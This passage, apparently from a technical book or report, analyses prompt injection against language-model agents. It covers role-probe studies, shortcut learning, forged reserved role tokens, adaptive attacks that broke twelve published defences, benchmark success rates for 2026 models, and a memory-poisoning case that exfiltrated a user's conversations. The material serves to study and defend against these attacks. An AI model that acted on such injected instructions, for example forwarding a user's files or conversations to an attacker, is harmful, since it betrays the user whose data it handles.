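Now an attacker writes user-style text in a tool result. Its state is (2, −0.5), so the probe computes 3.5 and labels the text "user". The second coordinate still indicates the correct source, whatever the style. Training did not force the probe to rely on that coordinate alone, because style did not vary in the training text. Web passages do vary in style, but they may contain few examples of the difference between a user's request and a tool's output, so a real probe could make the same mistake.

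If the second coordinate were 0.005t instead, the probe would give almost the same score, but the diagnosis would change. An attacker who can choose the style can make the first coordinates of user text and tool text equal, so that only the second coordinate distinguishes them. The two roles differ in that coordinate by 1 in the first version and by 0.01 in the second. Errors of 0.005 could make them indistinguishable in the second version, which is ill-conditioned in the same way as the nearly parallel channels. In the first version, the tag signal is strong enough, and the fault is that the decoder uses the wrong coordinate.

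It would help to train a new probe on data in which each style appears under every tag. If this probe recognised the tags on styles it had not seen in training, the hidden states would contain a usable role signal that the original probe had missed. If it failed, the signal might be too weak or in a form that no linear probe can read.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

The network's later layers can rely on the wrong signal for the same reason the probe can. In ordinary training data, the tag usually matches the style, subject and position of the text, so a model can perform equally well in training by using any of them. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by changing one signal at a time.

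The researchers began with a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained to resist prompt injection. A system prompt told it to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence telling it to ignore that rule. The model should reject this sentence when it comes from the user but follow it when it comes from the system. The trained model refused 99.8% of the requests when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system. The original model refused 100% and 74%, respectively, so training had removed most of its sensitivity to source and had apparently taught it to react to the wording of the attack.

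Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system gave a task and the user supplied text to process. When they swapped the contents of the two roles, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned that certain tasks count as instructions, whichever role they appear in. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance from 33% to 96% against one set of attacks that tried to extract the system prompt, and from 33% to 72% against attacks that tried to make the model grant access without the right password.

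But the improved model had learned another shortcut, giving priority to whatever came first in the prompt. In one test, it resisted every attack at first, but fewer than half once the researchers put a few general sentences before the system's main instruction. Changing only the position numbers that the network uses to keep track of word order had a similar effect, so the meaning of the added sentences was not the cause.

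Ye and colleagues found the same dependence on position inside gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the beginning of a prompt received a system score close to 100%, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn these shortcuts because the usual format does not mark roles strongly enough. To test this, they left a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between system text and user text, so that every token carried extra information about which side of the boundary it was on. With the original training data, resistance to the extraction attacks rose from 33% to 62% in Llama and from 70% to 92% in Gemma 2 9B. Making the boundary tags trainable, so that they could become more distinctive, raised resistance only to 35% and 75%.

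The swapped examples suggest that a weak signal is only part of the explanation. They helped Llama more than the gap in position numbers did, without changing the prompt format. The usual tags and word order therefore already contained enough information for the model to do much better, but the first round of training had not taught it to use that information. This does not show that the original hidden states were well separated, because training can also change those states.

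### When the tag signal is strong

An attacker would gain little from forging role tags if the tags never had much influence on the model. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* measures this influence without changing the visible text. The attacker's tool result contains imitation role markers, which reach the model either as reserved tokens or as several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters. The researchers split ordinary words elsewhere in the reserved-token version so that both versions had the same number of tokens.

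The table gives the attack success rate on 400 cases in which the injected instruction called for a harmful action. The last column gives the rate when plain words replaced the markers.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters, ordinary tokens | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

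In three of the four models, the reserved tokens raised the success rate by about 60 percentage points. These models had learned to give the tokens great authority. In Qwen3-8B, most of the increase came from the visible characters of the marker. But when the researchers stopped this model from reasoning before it acted, the difference between the first two columns grew from 8 to 50 points. The model had apparently used its reasoning to infer from the characters that a new turn had begun.

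The effect comes from the vector that represents the marker when it enters the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing that vector with another reserved token's left the attack at 96.1%, and replacing it with the nearest ordinary token's left it at 98.4%. Using the average of the vectors for the ordinary pieces gave only 58.4%. The network therefore treats at least one ordinary token much like a role marker. This resembles ill-conditioning, but the nearest vector may not be close. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest ordinary token did not have this effect.

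Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened the preference for reserved markers in all three pairs of models compared. The signal is therefore learned and can become strong.

These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that tags had only a weak effect, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. The forged markers were next to the attacker's instruction and indicated a new turn, while the tool tag in Ye and colleagues' test was at the beginning of the conversation. A marker could have a large effect at the start of a section and a smaller one on sentences far into it. The studies also used different models, except for the Qwen3 family, in which visible text mattered most.

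The evidence suggests that the main problem is a learned shortcut, and that a weak signal inside long sections makes the shortcut easier to learn. Models can respond strongly to reserved tokens, and better training examples can improve their use of the existing format. No result here shows that user text and tool text have nearly equal hidden states, which ill-conditioning would require.

### What linear probes can and cannot establish

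A linear probe can distinguish roles only if a flat boundary separates the model's internal states for them. Ye and colleagues report that every model they tried separated user text from assistant text this way, but that private reasoning was separable less often and that gpt-oss-20b was an unusually clear case. If a probe fails, the model may still represent the role in a curved arrangement of states that later layers can read.

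Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe recovers. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from the system and the user, such as one to reply in plain text and another to reply in a structured data format. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction only 10% of the time. Yet a linear probe on the hidden state before the reply began predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style reached 80%, so the hidden state added 17 points.

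The researchers built probes by three methods, and the directions were far from parallel, with average cosines of 0.02 to 0.30. They then tested whether pushing the hidden state along a direction would make the model follow the system more often. In four conflicts where it originally did so 13% of the time, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 16%, while the average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53%. The direction that best predicts the model's decision can therefore have little influence on it. Predicting the winner of a conflict, as these probes did, is also a different task from identifying who wrote a passage.

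Probes can pick up irrelevant differences too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that tests of injection probes often compare the moment when an agent reads an attack with other moments in the same run. Those moments also differ in how long the run has lasted and how much text the agent has just read. A fairer comparison uses the same moment in a run without the injection. Training role probes on identical text under different tags removes many such differences, but Ye and colleagues still compare inputs with different wording when they predict attack success.

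The range of models is also narrow. Ye and colleagues measured the conflict between style and tags in four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and both tests that linked probe scores to attack success used only gpt-oss-20b. They report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. Researchers outside the companies cannot use probes on those models, so it is unclear whether the models now represent roles better or have learned to recognise this attack.

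### Comparing pairs that differ only in role

The distance measurements used different texts, and the role probes gave probabilities instead of distances. An experiment that combines the two approaches could test the inverse-problem explanation directly. The pairs that Ye and colleagues built to train their probes would be suitable for it.

The examiner builds each pair by placing a passage x in the same conversation twice, once under a user tag and once under a tool tag. If one tag is longer, the examiner adds filler to keep the passage at the same position. The passages should include requests, web prose and program output, so that style varies independently of the tag.

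**Measure the role gap.** If h_U(x) and h_T(x) are the hidden states at the same token under the two tags, the gap is

g(x) = ‖h_U(x) − h_T(x)‖

The examiner measures the gap between the model's states under different role tags at every layer and at several distances from the tag, since the tag's effect may fade inside a long passage. The examiner then divides the gap by how far a harmless rewording moves the state under a fixed tag. This ratio shows whether the role signal is large or small compared with ordinary variation.

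**Let the text change.** The examiner fixes what an attacker may do. For example, the attacker may change up to k tokens but may not produce a reserved token, and the passage must still contain the same instruction. The remaining gap is

G(k) = min ‖h_U(x″) − h_T(x′)‖

where x′ and x″ range over all permitted versions of the passage. The two versions may differ because a decoder has to tell tool text apart from anything a user might plausibly have written. In the example with two coordinates, the gap for a fixed text is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, but it falls to 1 when the style is free to vary.

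The examiner looks for the smallest k at which the gap G(k) closes. The injectivity theorem rules out an exact collision, so the examiner needs a tolerance τ, such as the largest error that rounding causes in a hidden state. The gap counts as closed when G(k) is at most 2τ, because errors of up to τ can then move both states to the same point. Closing the gap proves that the roles can be confused, but failing to close it gives only limited reassurance because no search can try every permitted text.

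The examiner trains new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the pairs in all the styles, then tests them on new styles, including text written to fool them. The examiner then pushes the hidden states along the direction a classifier finds, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did, to test whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

If changing a few words closes the gap between the model's representations of the roles, the roles are ill-conditioned at that layer, and no decoder that reads the same states can separate them reliably. If the gap remains and a new classifier can identify the roles, but the model still follows instructions in the web page, the model is using a shortcut, and better training could help. The gap might also be wide near the tag and nearly closed a thousand tokens later, in which case the role signal must be made to persist through the whole passage.

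## Testing the separation with prompt injection attacks

An attacker harms a user only if the assistant acts on the attacker's text, and measuring hidden states cannot show whether it will. The examiner therefore also has to attack the complete assistant, with its tags, tools and filters in place, and count how often the attacks work.

### Designing the test

The attacker's goal should be something a program can check, such as getting a particular file sent to a particular server. If a language model judges the result instead, text written to fool the assistant may fool the judge too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warned of this in *The Attacker Moves Second* and checked their own successful attacks by hand.

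The attack's goal should also test whether the model can tell the channels apart. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison no matter who asks, so its refusal does not show that it recognised the source of the request. A better test uses an action that would be fine if the user had requested it, such as forwarding an email.

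The examiner can then place the same instruction in the user's message and in a tool result. If the model obeys 95% of the time when the instruction is in the user's message and 5% when it is in the tool result, the source strongly affects whether it obeys. If the rates are 5% and 4%, attacks rarely succeed, but the source has little effect. The version of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues trained to resist injection showed this second pattern. It refused almost equally often whether the instruction came from the user or the system.

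The examiner also has to decide what text the attacker controls. Natanzi and Tang's list of attackers includes one who types prompts directly and another who controls web pages, PDFs, emails or code repositories that the assistant may read later. The second attacker usually can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the role tags. Attackers also differ in what they can see. Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of access: the whole model including its parameters, its outputs with their probabilities, and its outputs alone.

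The test should also include harmless tasks. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations often overlook how a defence harms legitimate users. An assistant that ignored every web page would have an attack success rate of zero, but it could not summarise a page for a user.

### One attempt and many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. An attacker fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the probability of at least one success is

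1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 2025 model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent.

| Attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
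| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate falls short because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 10 of 100 scenarios each fail 10% of the time and the other 90 never fail. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken into only about 10% of them, because repeat successes against the same scenario don't raise the total. In one test of Claude Opus 5, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those five had been spread at random, they would typically have hit about four different scenarios.

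Learning from failed attempts can raise an attacker's success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender treated every round as a new conversation. The success rate was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. A constant 1% chance per round would give about 14% over 15 rounds, so the 19.0% figure suggests that the attackers learned something, although the first-round rate is based on very few successes.

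The per-attempt rate is more useful when one attack reaches many people. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 inboxes and the assistant obeys it 1% of the time, the attack compromises ten inboxes on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success in many attempts matters more when an attacker can keep trying against one valuable target.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

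Many evaluations replay a fixed list of old attacks. A defence can do well on such a list because its developers trained it on similar examples, but a real attacker will look for something different. An adaptive attack is one designed or revised against the particular defence being tested.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way. They used several kinds of automated search and ran a competition with more than 500 people. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table gives the results of the automated adaptive attacks.

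| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt design | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt design | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt design | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Above 90% |
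| Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |

On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

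The defences can't be ranked from these rows, because the researchers followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they expected to work best. The StruQ results are more informative about separating channels than those for RPO and Circuit Breakers, which mainly target jailbreaks, because StruQ's reserved tokens kept the correct source available in every successful attack.

Human attackers succeeded against every defence they tried. Nasr and colleagues compared them with an automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that combining three automated attacking models produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

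Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their success rates therefore do not estimate how often ordinary attackers succeed, but they show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks can be almost meaningless.

### Results for models released in 2026

Gray Swan's current benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which it selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against that model in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The 15-attempt figure was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company. For most other rivals, it was between 24%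 and 53%. The conditions differed, because the Claude models ran with filters that block dangerous requests or pass them to an older model, while the rivals ran as their public services, with whatever filters those include.

These figures depend on how recent the attacks are. In July, The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier edition of the benchmark. On the September edition, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate more than doubled. Some of the attacks are tailored to models that competitors have already attacked. Those models tend to do worse, so Anthropic left them out of the comparison.

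Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Comparable figures from other companies are harder to find. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for the older GPT-5.2 gave injection scores but did not show how attack success changes with repeated attempts.

The results change with a stronger attacker. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade against earlier Claude models, using the same 40 coding scenarios that serve as the test. Shade then makes 200 attempts per scenario on the newer models. In 2026 Gray Swan built a second version of Shade with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives results with the models reasoning before they act. The last column gives results with an added safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions.

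| Model | First version, attempts | First version, scenarios | Second version, attempts | Second version, scenarios | Second version with safeguard, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

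Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to resisting 9%, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. It also went from being more robust than Fable 5.1 to less robust. The safeguard cut the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

The results in the Fable 5.1 row mostly come from a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. A filter for requests related to hacking sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't prove that it would have resisted the rest, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. An examiner should test the whole system to find out whether a user is safe, but needs results for the model alone to learn how it separates its channels.

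The type of task also matters, but not consistently. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding. Against Shade, it was far more vulnerable in coding than in the graphical interface, where only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

With all safeguards on, no attack against Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Attempts within a scenario are related, so it is safer to count scenarios rather than attempts, which gives a limit of about 2.7%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, which Anthropic's testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7, not against Fable 5.1 and its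 safeguards.

The study by Jain and colleagues, done outside the companies that make the models, found that attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). But in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. An average over scenarios can therefore hide a weakness that matters for a particular use.

### Comparing the results with the four predictions

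If ill-conditioning explains prompt injection, targeted changes should do far more harm than random ones. The jump from 1% to above 95% seems to fit this prediction, but people had written the fixed attacks to work against other models, so those attacks were not random. The comparison shows that tailoring an attack to its target matters, which we would expect under nearly any explanation of prompt injection.

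Harm should also grow as the channels' representations become more similar. The best evidence is that attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded more often when a role probe scored the injected text as more like user text. Ill-conditioning could explain this, but so could the model having learned to rely on style, and the evidence fits both equally well because the score doesn't measure the distance between the two roles' hidden states.

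Attack success rates cannot directly test the third prediction, that successful attacks lie along the weak directions, because they do not measure how the hidden states moved, but they do provide some indirect evidence. If each model had one weak direction between user text and tool text, and this caused most failures, then a model that was weak in one scenario would probably be weak in most. Jain and colleagues found that the ranking of the models varied widely between scenarios, with an agreement of 0.21 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some of the disagreement could be chance, as each model faced only about 15 attacks per scenario, but the result gives little support to the idea that each model has a single weakness shared across scenarios.

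The fourth prediction is that an independent measurement helps more than a better decoder. Spotlighting adds extra marks to show which text to trust, but it made no measurable difference to the kinds of attack that succeeded. This counts against ill-conditioning, unless the network represents the extra marks as weakly as the original tags. Sonnet 5's results also suggest that the decoder matters. The second version of Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.30% of attempts when the model acted immediately and 19.47% when it reasoned first. Reasoning adds no information about the source, so the model must have made better use of the information it already had, though it may have used that information to judge whether the action was harmful. Reasoning did not help Opus 5, where the success rate rose from 84.94% to 90.93%.

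### Large changes, discrete words and fixed tags

Noise amplification describes the effect of an error of limited size, but an attacker who writes a web page can add whole paragraphs, and a large enough error makes any system fail. Noise of length 0.71 can make even two perpendicular channels of strength 1 indistinguishable, although they are as well-conditioned as possible. A successful attack with unlimited text therefore does not show that a model is ill-conditioned. An examiner could test for that by limiting the number of tokens the attacker may change and measuring how success grows with the limit. Success after one or two harmless-looking edits would be much better evidence of ill-conditioning than success with a page of argument.

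Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes a conclusion by Ye and colleagues that does warn of attacks closer to this picture, in which seemingly innocuous text gradually shifts a model's internal state. They present this as a threat that continuous role boundaries make possible.

Text also cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but the smallest edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. One token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "send the file" becomes "never send the file", and a model should respond strongly to that edit. An image classifier, by contrast, is wrong to change its answer after an invisible change to a photograph. High sensitivity alone is therefore not a fault, and the examiner has to judge whether the change should have affected the answer.

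For images, algorithms that follow the gradient need little compute and beat defences more reliably than any human could. Skilled people often do better than these algorithms at attacking language models. According to Nasr and colleagues, the algorithms are still unreliable for language models because the space of prompts is discrete and small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects.

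The role tags have no good counterpart in the sensor example, because the attacker there could disturb every reading. Suppose that system had one more sensor, which the attacker could not disturb, and that it read 1 when the first channel was active and −1 when the second was. A decoder that used only this sensor would always be right, whatever happened to the other 10,000 readings. A reserved role tag is the equivalent of this sensor in a model's input. Ill-conditioning can then arise only inside the network, if the tag has too little effect on the hidden states that later layers use.

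### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

A model can also recognise that an instruction came from a web page and follow it regardless. Let m be the probability that the model mistakes the source, a the probability that it obeys after such a mistake, and b the probability that it obeys when it has identified the source correctly. The attack success rate is

ma + (1 − m)b

Suppose a model misidentifies the source of the injected text in 5% of attempts (m), and the attack succeeds in 90% of those attempts (a) and 20% of the rest (b). The overall success rate is 23.5%, and perfect recognition of the source would reduce it only to 20%. If instead m = 50% and b = 2%, the overall rate is 46%, and perfect recognition would reduce it to 2%. An examiner therefore can't tell from the attack success rate alone whether better source recognition would prevent most of the successful attacks.

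The attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected suggest that both kinds of failure occur. Most of the successful attacks on training-based defences imitated the system's own text, which points to mistaken identity. Another defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. One successful attack on it presented the malicious task as a step that the request required. Repeating the request did not help, because the model could keep track of the request, correctly identify the extra step as coming from a tool, and still treat it as something the user would want done.

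Ye and colleagues expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models gain genuine role perception. The formula shows why role perception might not be enough. The examiner could estimate the two kinds of failure separately by recording a role probe's score for the injected instruction in every attempt, then comparing how often attacks succeed when the probe assigns the instruction to the user and when it assigns it to the tool. The probe would first have to pass the test with varied styles, or the examiner would mistake its errors for the model's. Asking the model who wrote the instruction is simpler, but the question may make the model more cautious, and its answer may not match the representation that guides its actions.

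### Data that should contain instructions

Sometimes an assistant ought to follow instructions found in data. Suppose a user asks it to install a program by following the guide in the program's repository. The guide includes instructions to run a setup script and then send the user's configuration file to an outside address for diagnostics. Both instructions come from the same source with the same tag, so a perfect decoder of sources would treat them alike. The first is part of what the user asked for, and the second probably isn't. To decide between them, the assistant has to judge what the user's request covers, and measuring how well the model separates its channels can't provide that judgement.

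*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that this flexibility is central to agents. Users often give incomplete instructions and expect the agent to work out the rest from what it finds. Agents also depend on tool descriptions and on add-ons that contain written procedures. Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads a script from elsewhere, but the script usually has an explicit address, and the page's owner has chosen to include it. An agent has much less information about where an instruction came from, and it has no equivalent of the page's owner to vouch for it.

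A fair test therefore pairs each attack with a task in which following instructions in the data is correct. The examiner might use the same installation guide with and without the line about the configuration file, and measure how often the assistant completes the installation and how often it sends the file. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in tool results will rarely send the file, but it will also often fail to complete the installation.

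The test should also span several conversations, because software can lose track of a text's source after the model has read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory, which normally holds the user's preferences. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. If the memory does not record where each entry came from, a planted instruction and a genuine preference with the same wording enter the next conversation as identical tokens, and the model can no longer recover the source.

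## Choosing a repair

A repair can change the decoder, the signal that reaches it, or the actions that its answer can trigger. None of these helps if the software loses the source of a text, as ChatGPT's memory did with the planted instruction. No later step can restore the source, so the developer has to record it first.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the decoder by training it on attacked inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its goal as a minimax problem:

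min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the network with parameters θ. The loss L is large when the network is wrong. The set S contains every change the attacker may make, for example every change that alters no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change. E averages that loss over all images, and training adjusts θ to make the average as small as possible.

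Training can only approximate the inner maximum. For each image, Bartoldson and colleagues start from a small random change and take ten steps. Each step moves every pixel by 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then limits its total change to 8 levels. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a search can miss the worst change, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. This doesn't guarantee robustness, and the examiner has to attack the finished network to find out how robust it is.

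RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the results of such attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

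MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The modified network scores 75.28% on the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, which would put it first, but a further attack lowers its score to 73.10%.

The table probably understates how much ordinary accuracy the leading network loses. The difference is only about one point, but the leading network is larger than the ordinary one in the table and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with better-matched ordinary ones. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so the leading robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. On average, robust networks were 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design on CIFAR-10, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred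 classes. About half of these comparisons used a related design because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one.

Some of this loss is unavoidable if the fault is reliance on brittle patterns. In the earlier example, a rule that ignored the fragile measurement x₂ was far more robust, but it was slightly less accurate on unaltered images because x₂ carried real evidence about the class.

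Larger networks and more data will probably not close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. They also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. In a small test, people also labeled about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and they missed the rest because the changes had made those images look like something else. For those images, the attacker is allowed changes large enough to reach another class, so no decoder should be expected to return the original label. Human performance is therefore evidence that most, but not all, of these images are robustly separable.

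### Limiting how much a network can amplify

A network with a known Lipschitz constant does come with a guarantee. Suppose the constant is L, the highest class score is F₁ and the second highest is F₂. Brau and colleagues show that no change to the input shorter than

(F₁ − F₂) / (√2·L)

can alter the predicted class. If the scores differ by 0.5 and L is 1, the prediction is safe from any change of length up to 0.35. The guarantee covers stability only, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong for all nearby images.

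A useful value of L is hard to find. As with condition numbers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound that grows quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can double a change, the safe length in the example shrinks to about 0.0003. Researchers therefore build networks from layers that cannot lengthen any change, often with weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between 1 and 2 billion parameters. This raised the share of ImageNet images classified correctly with a guarantee by up to 8% for changes of length 1.

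This repair can work only when the channels' observations are far enough apart, as the two systems of 10,000 sensors show. In the first, the observations were perpendicular, and the faulty decoder used only two sensors. A decoder that takes the inner product of the readings with each channel's pattern has L = 1 and a score gap of 1, so it is safe against perturbations up to length 0.71. That is half the distance between the observations, and no decoder could do better. In the second system, the observations were only 0.02 apart, so no decoder could be safe beyond 0.01 for both channels. Limiting L there would just make the two scores nearly equal.

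Lipschitz limits are hard to apply to prompt injection. Standard attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, and LipNeXt avoids attention. Even with a bound, the guarantee would cover only small changes to the input, and an attacker who controls a web page can replace every word on it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train language models to obey some sources of instructions over others. Wallace and several co-authors proposed this approach, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instructions, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

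*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI now uses, which ranks the system first, then the developer, the user and tools. Every possible response is acceptable at first, and each source's instructions, applied in rank order, narrow the acceptable responses to those that satisfy them. The model ignores a source's instructions if none of the remaining responses would satisfy them. For example, if the system forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no remaining response can satisfy the user, and the model should refuse.

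This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but a prompt injection does not always conflict with the user's request. A user who asks for a summary of a web page has not forbidden anything else, so if the page contains an instruction to upload the user's credentials, the model can follow both. The rule excludes that response only if a higher-ranking source also tells the model not to act on instructions in web pages, or to do only what the user's task requires.

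Guo and colleagues designed their training to prevent shortcuts. The tasks are easy, such as including the word "kiwi" in a response, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong source. A program checks each response because an attacker could fool a language model doing the checking. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. During training, a second model writes attacks, tries them on the current version of the model being trained and revises them, much as the inner search does in adversarial training for images.

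This method raised the share of GPT-5-Mini's responses that respected the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate in chats against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. Its score on resolving conflicts between the system and the developer stayed at 86%.

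*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a trained hierarchy can still fail when the model internally gives too much weight to the lower-ranking request. That is a fault in how the model uses the source, and more varied training may reduce it.

### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to separate just two sources, trusted instructions and untrusted data. StruQ combines its reserved tokens and filter with training on examples that contain injected instructions. SecAlign gives the model a user's instruction, an injected instruction in the data, and two responses. Training raises the probability of the response that obeys the user relative to the one that obeys the injection.

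Adaptive attacks broke both methods in Nasr and colleagues' tests. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a different set of attacks, which varied the context of the injection, succeeded 17.5% of the time against a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters, the same rate as without a defence. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the tests used only about 40 cases, so small differences between defences mean little.

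SecAlign can also damage a model when there is no attack. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested the 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with all the text marked as trusted. It solved 92.2% without a worked example but 2.0% with one placed before the question, often because it answered the example instead. The original Llama model solved 93.7% with the example. In a longer conversation, the SecAlign model wrote a recipe for pad thai, then returned to the recipe when the user asked about giving a mouse a cookie.

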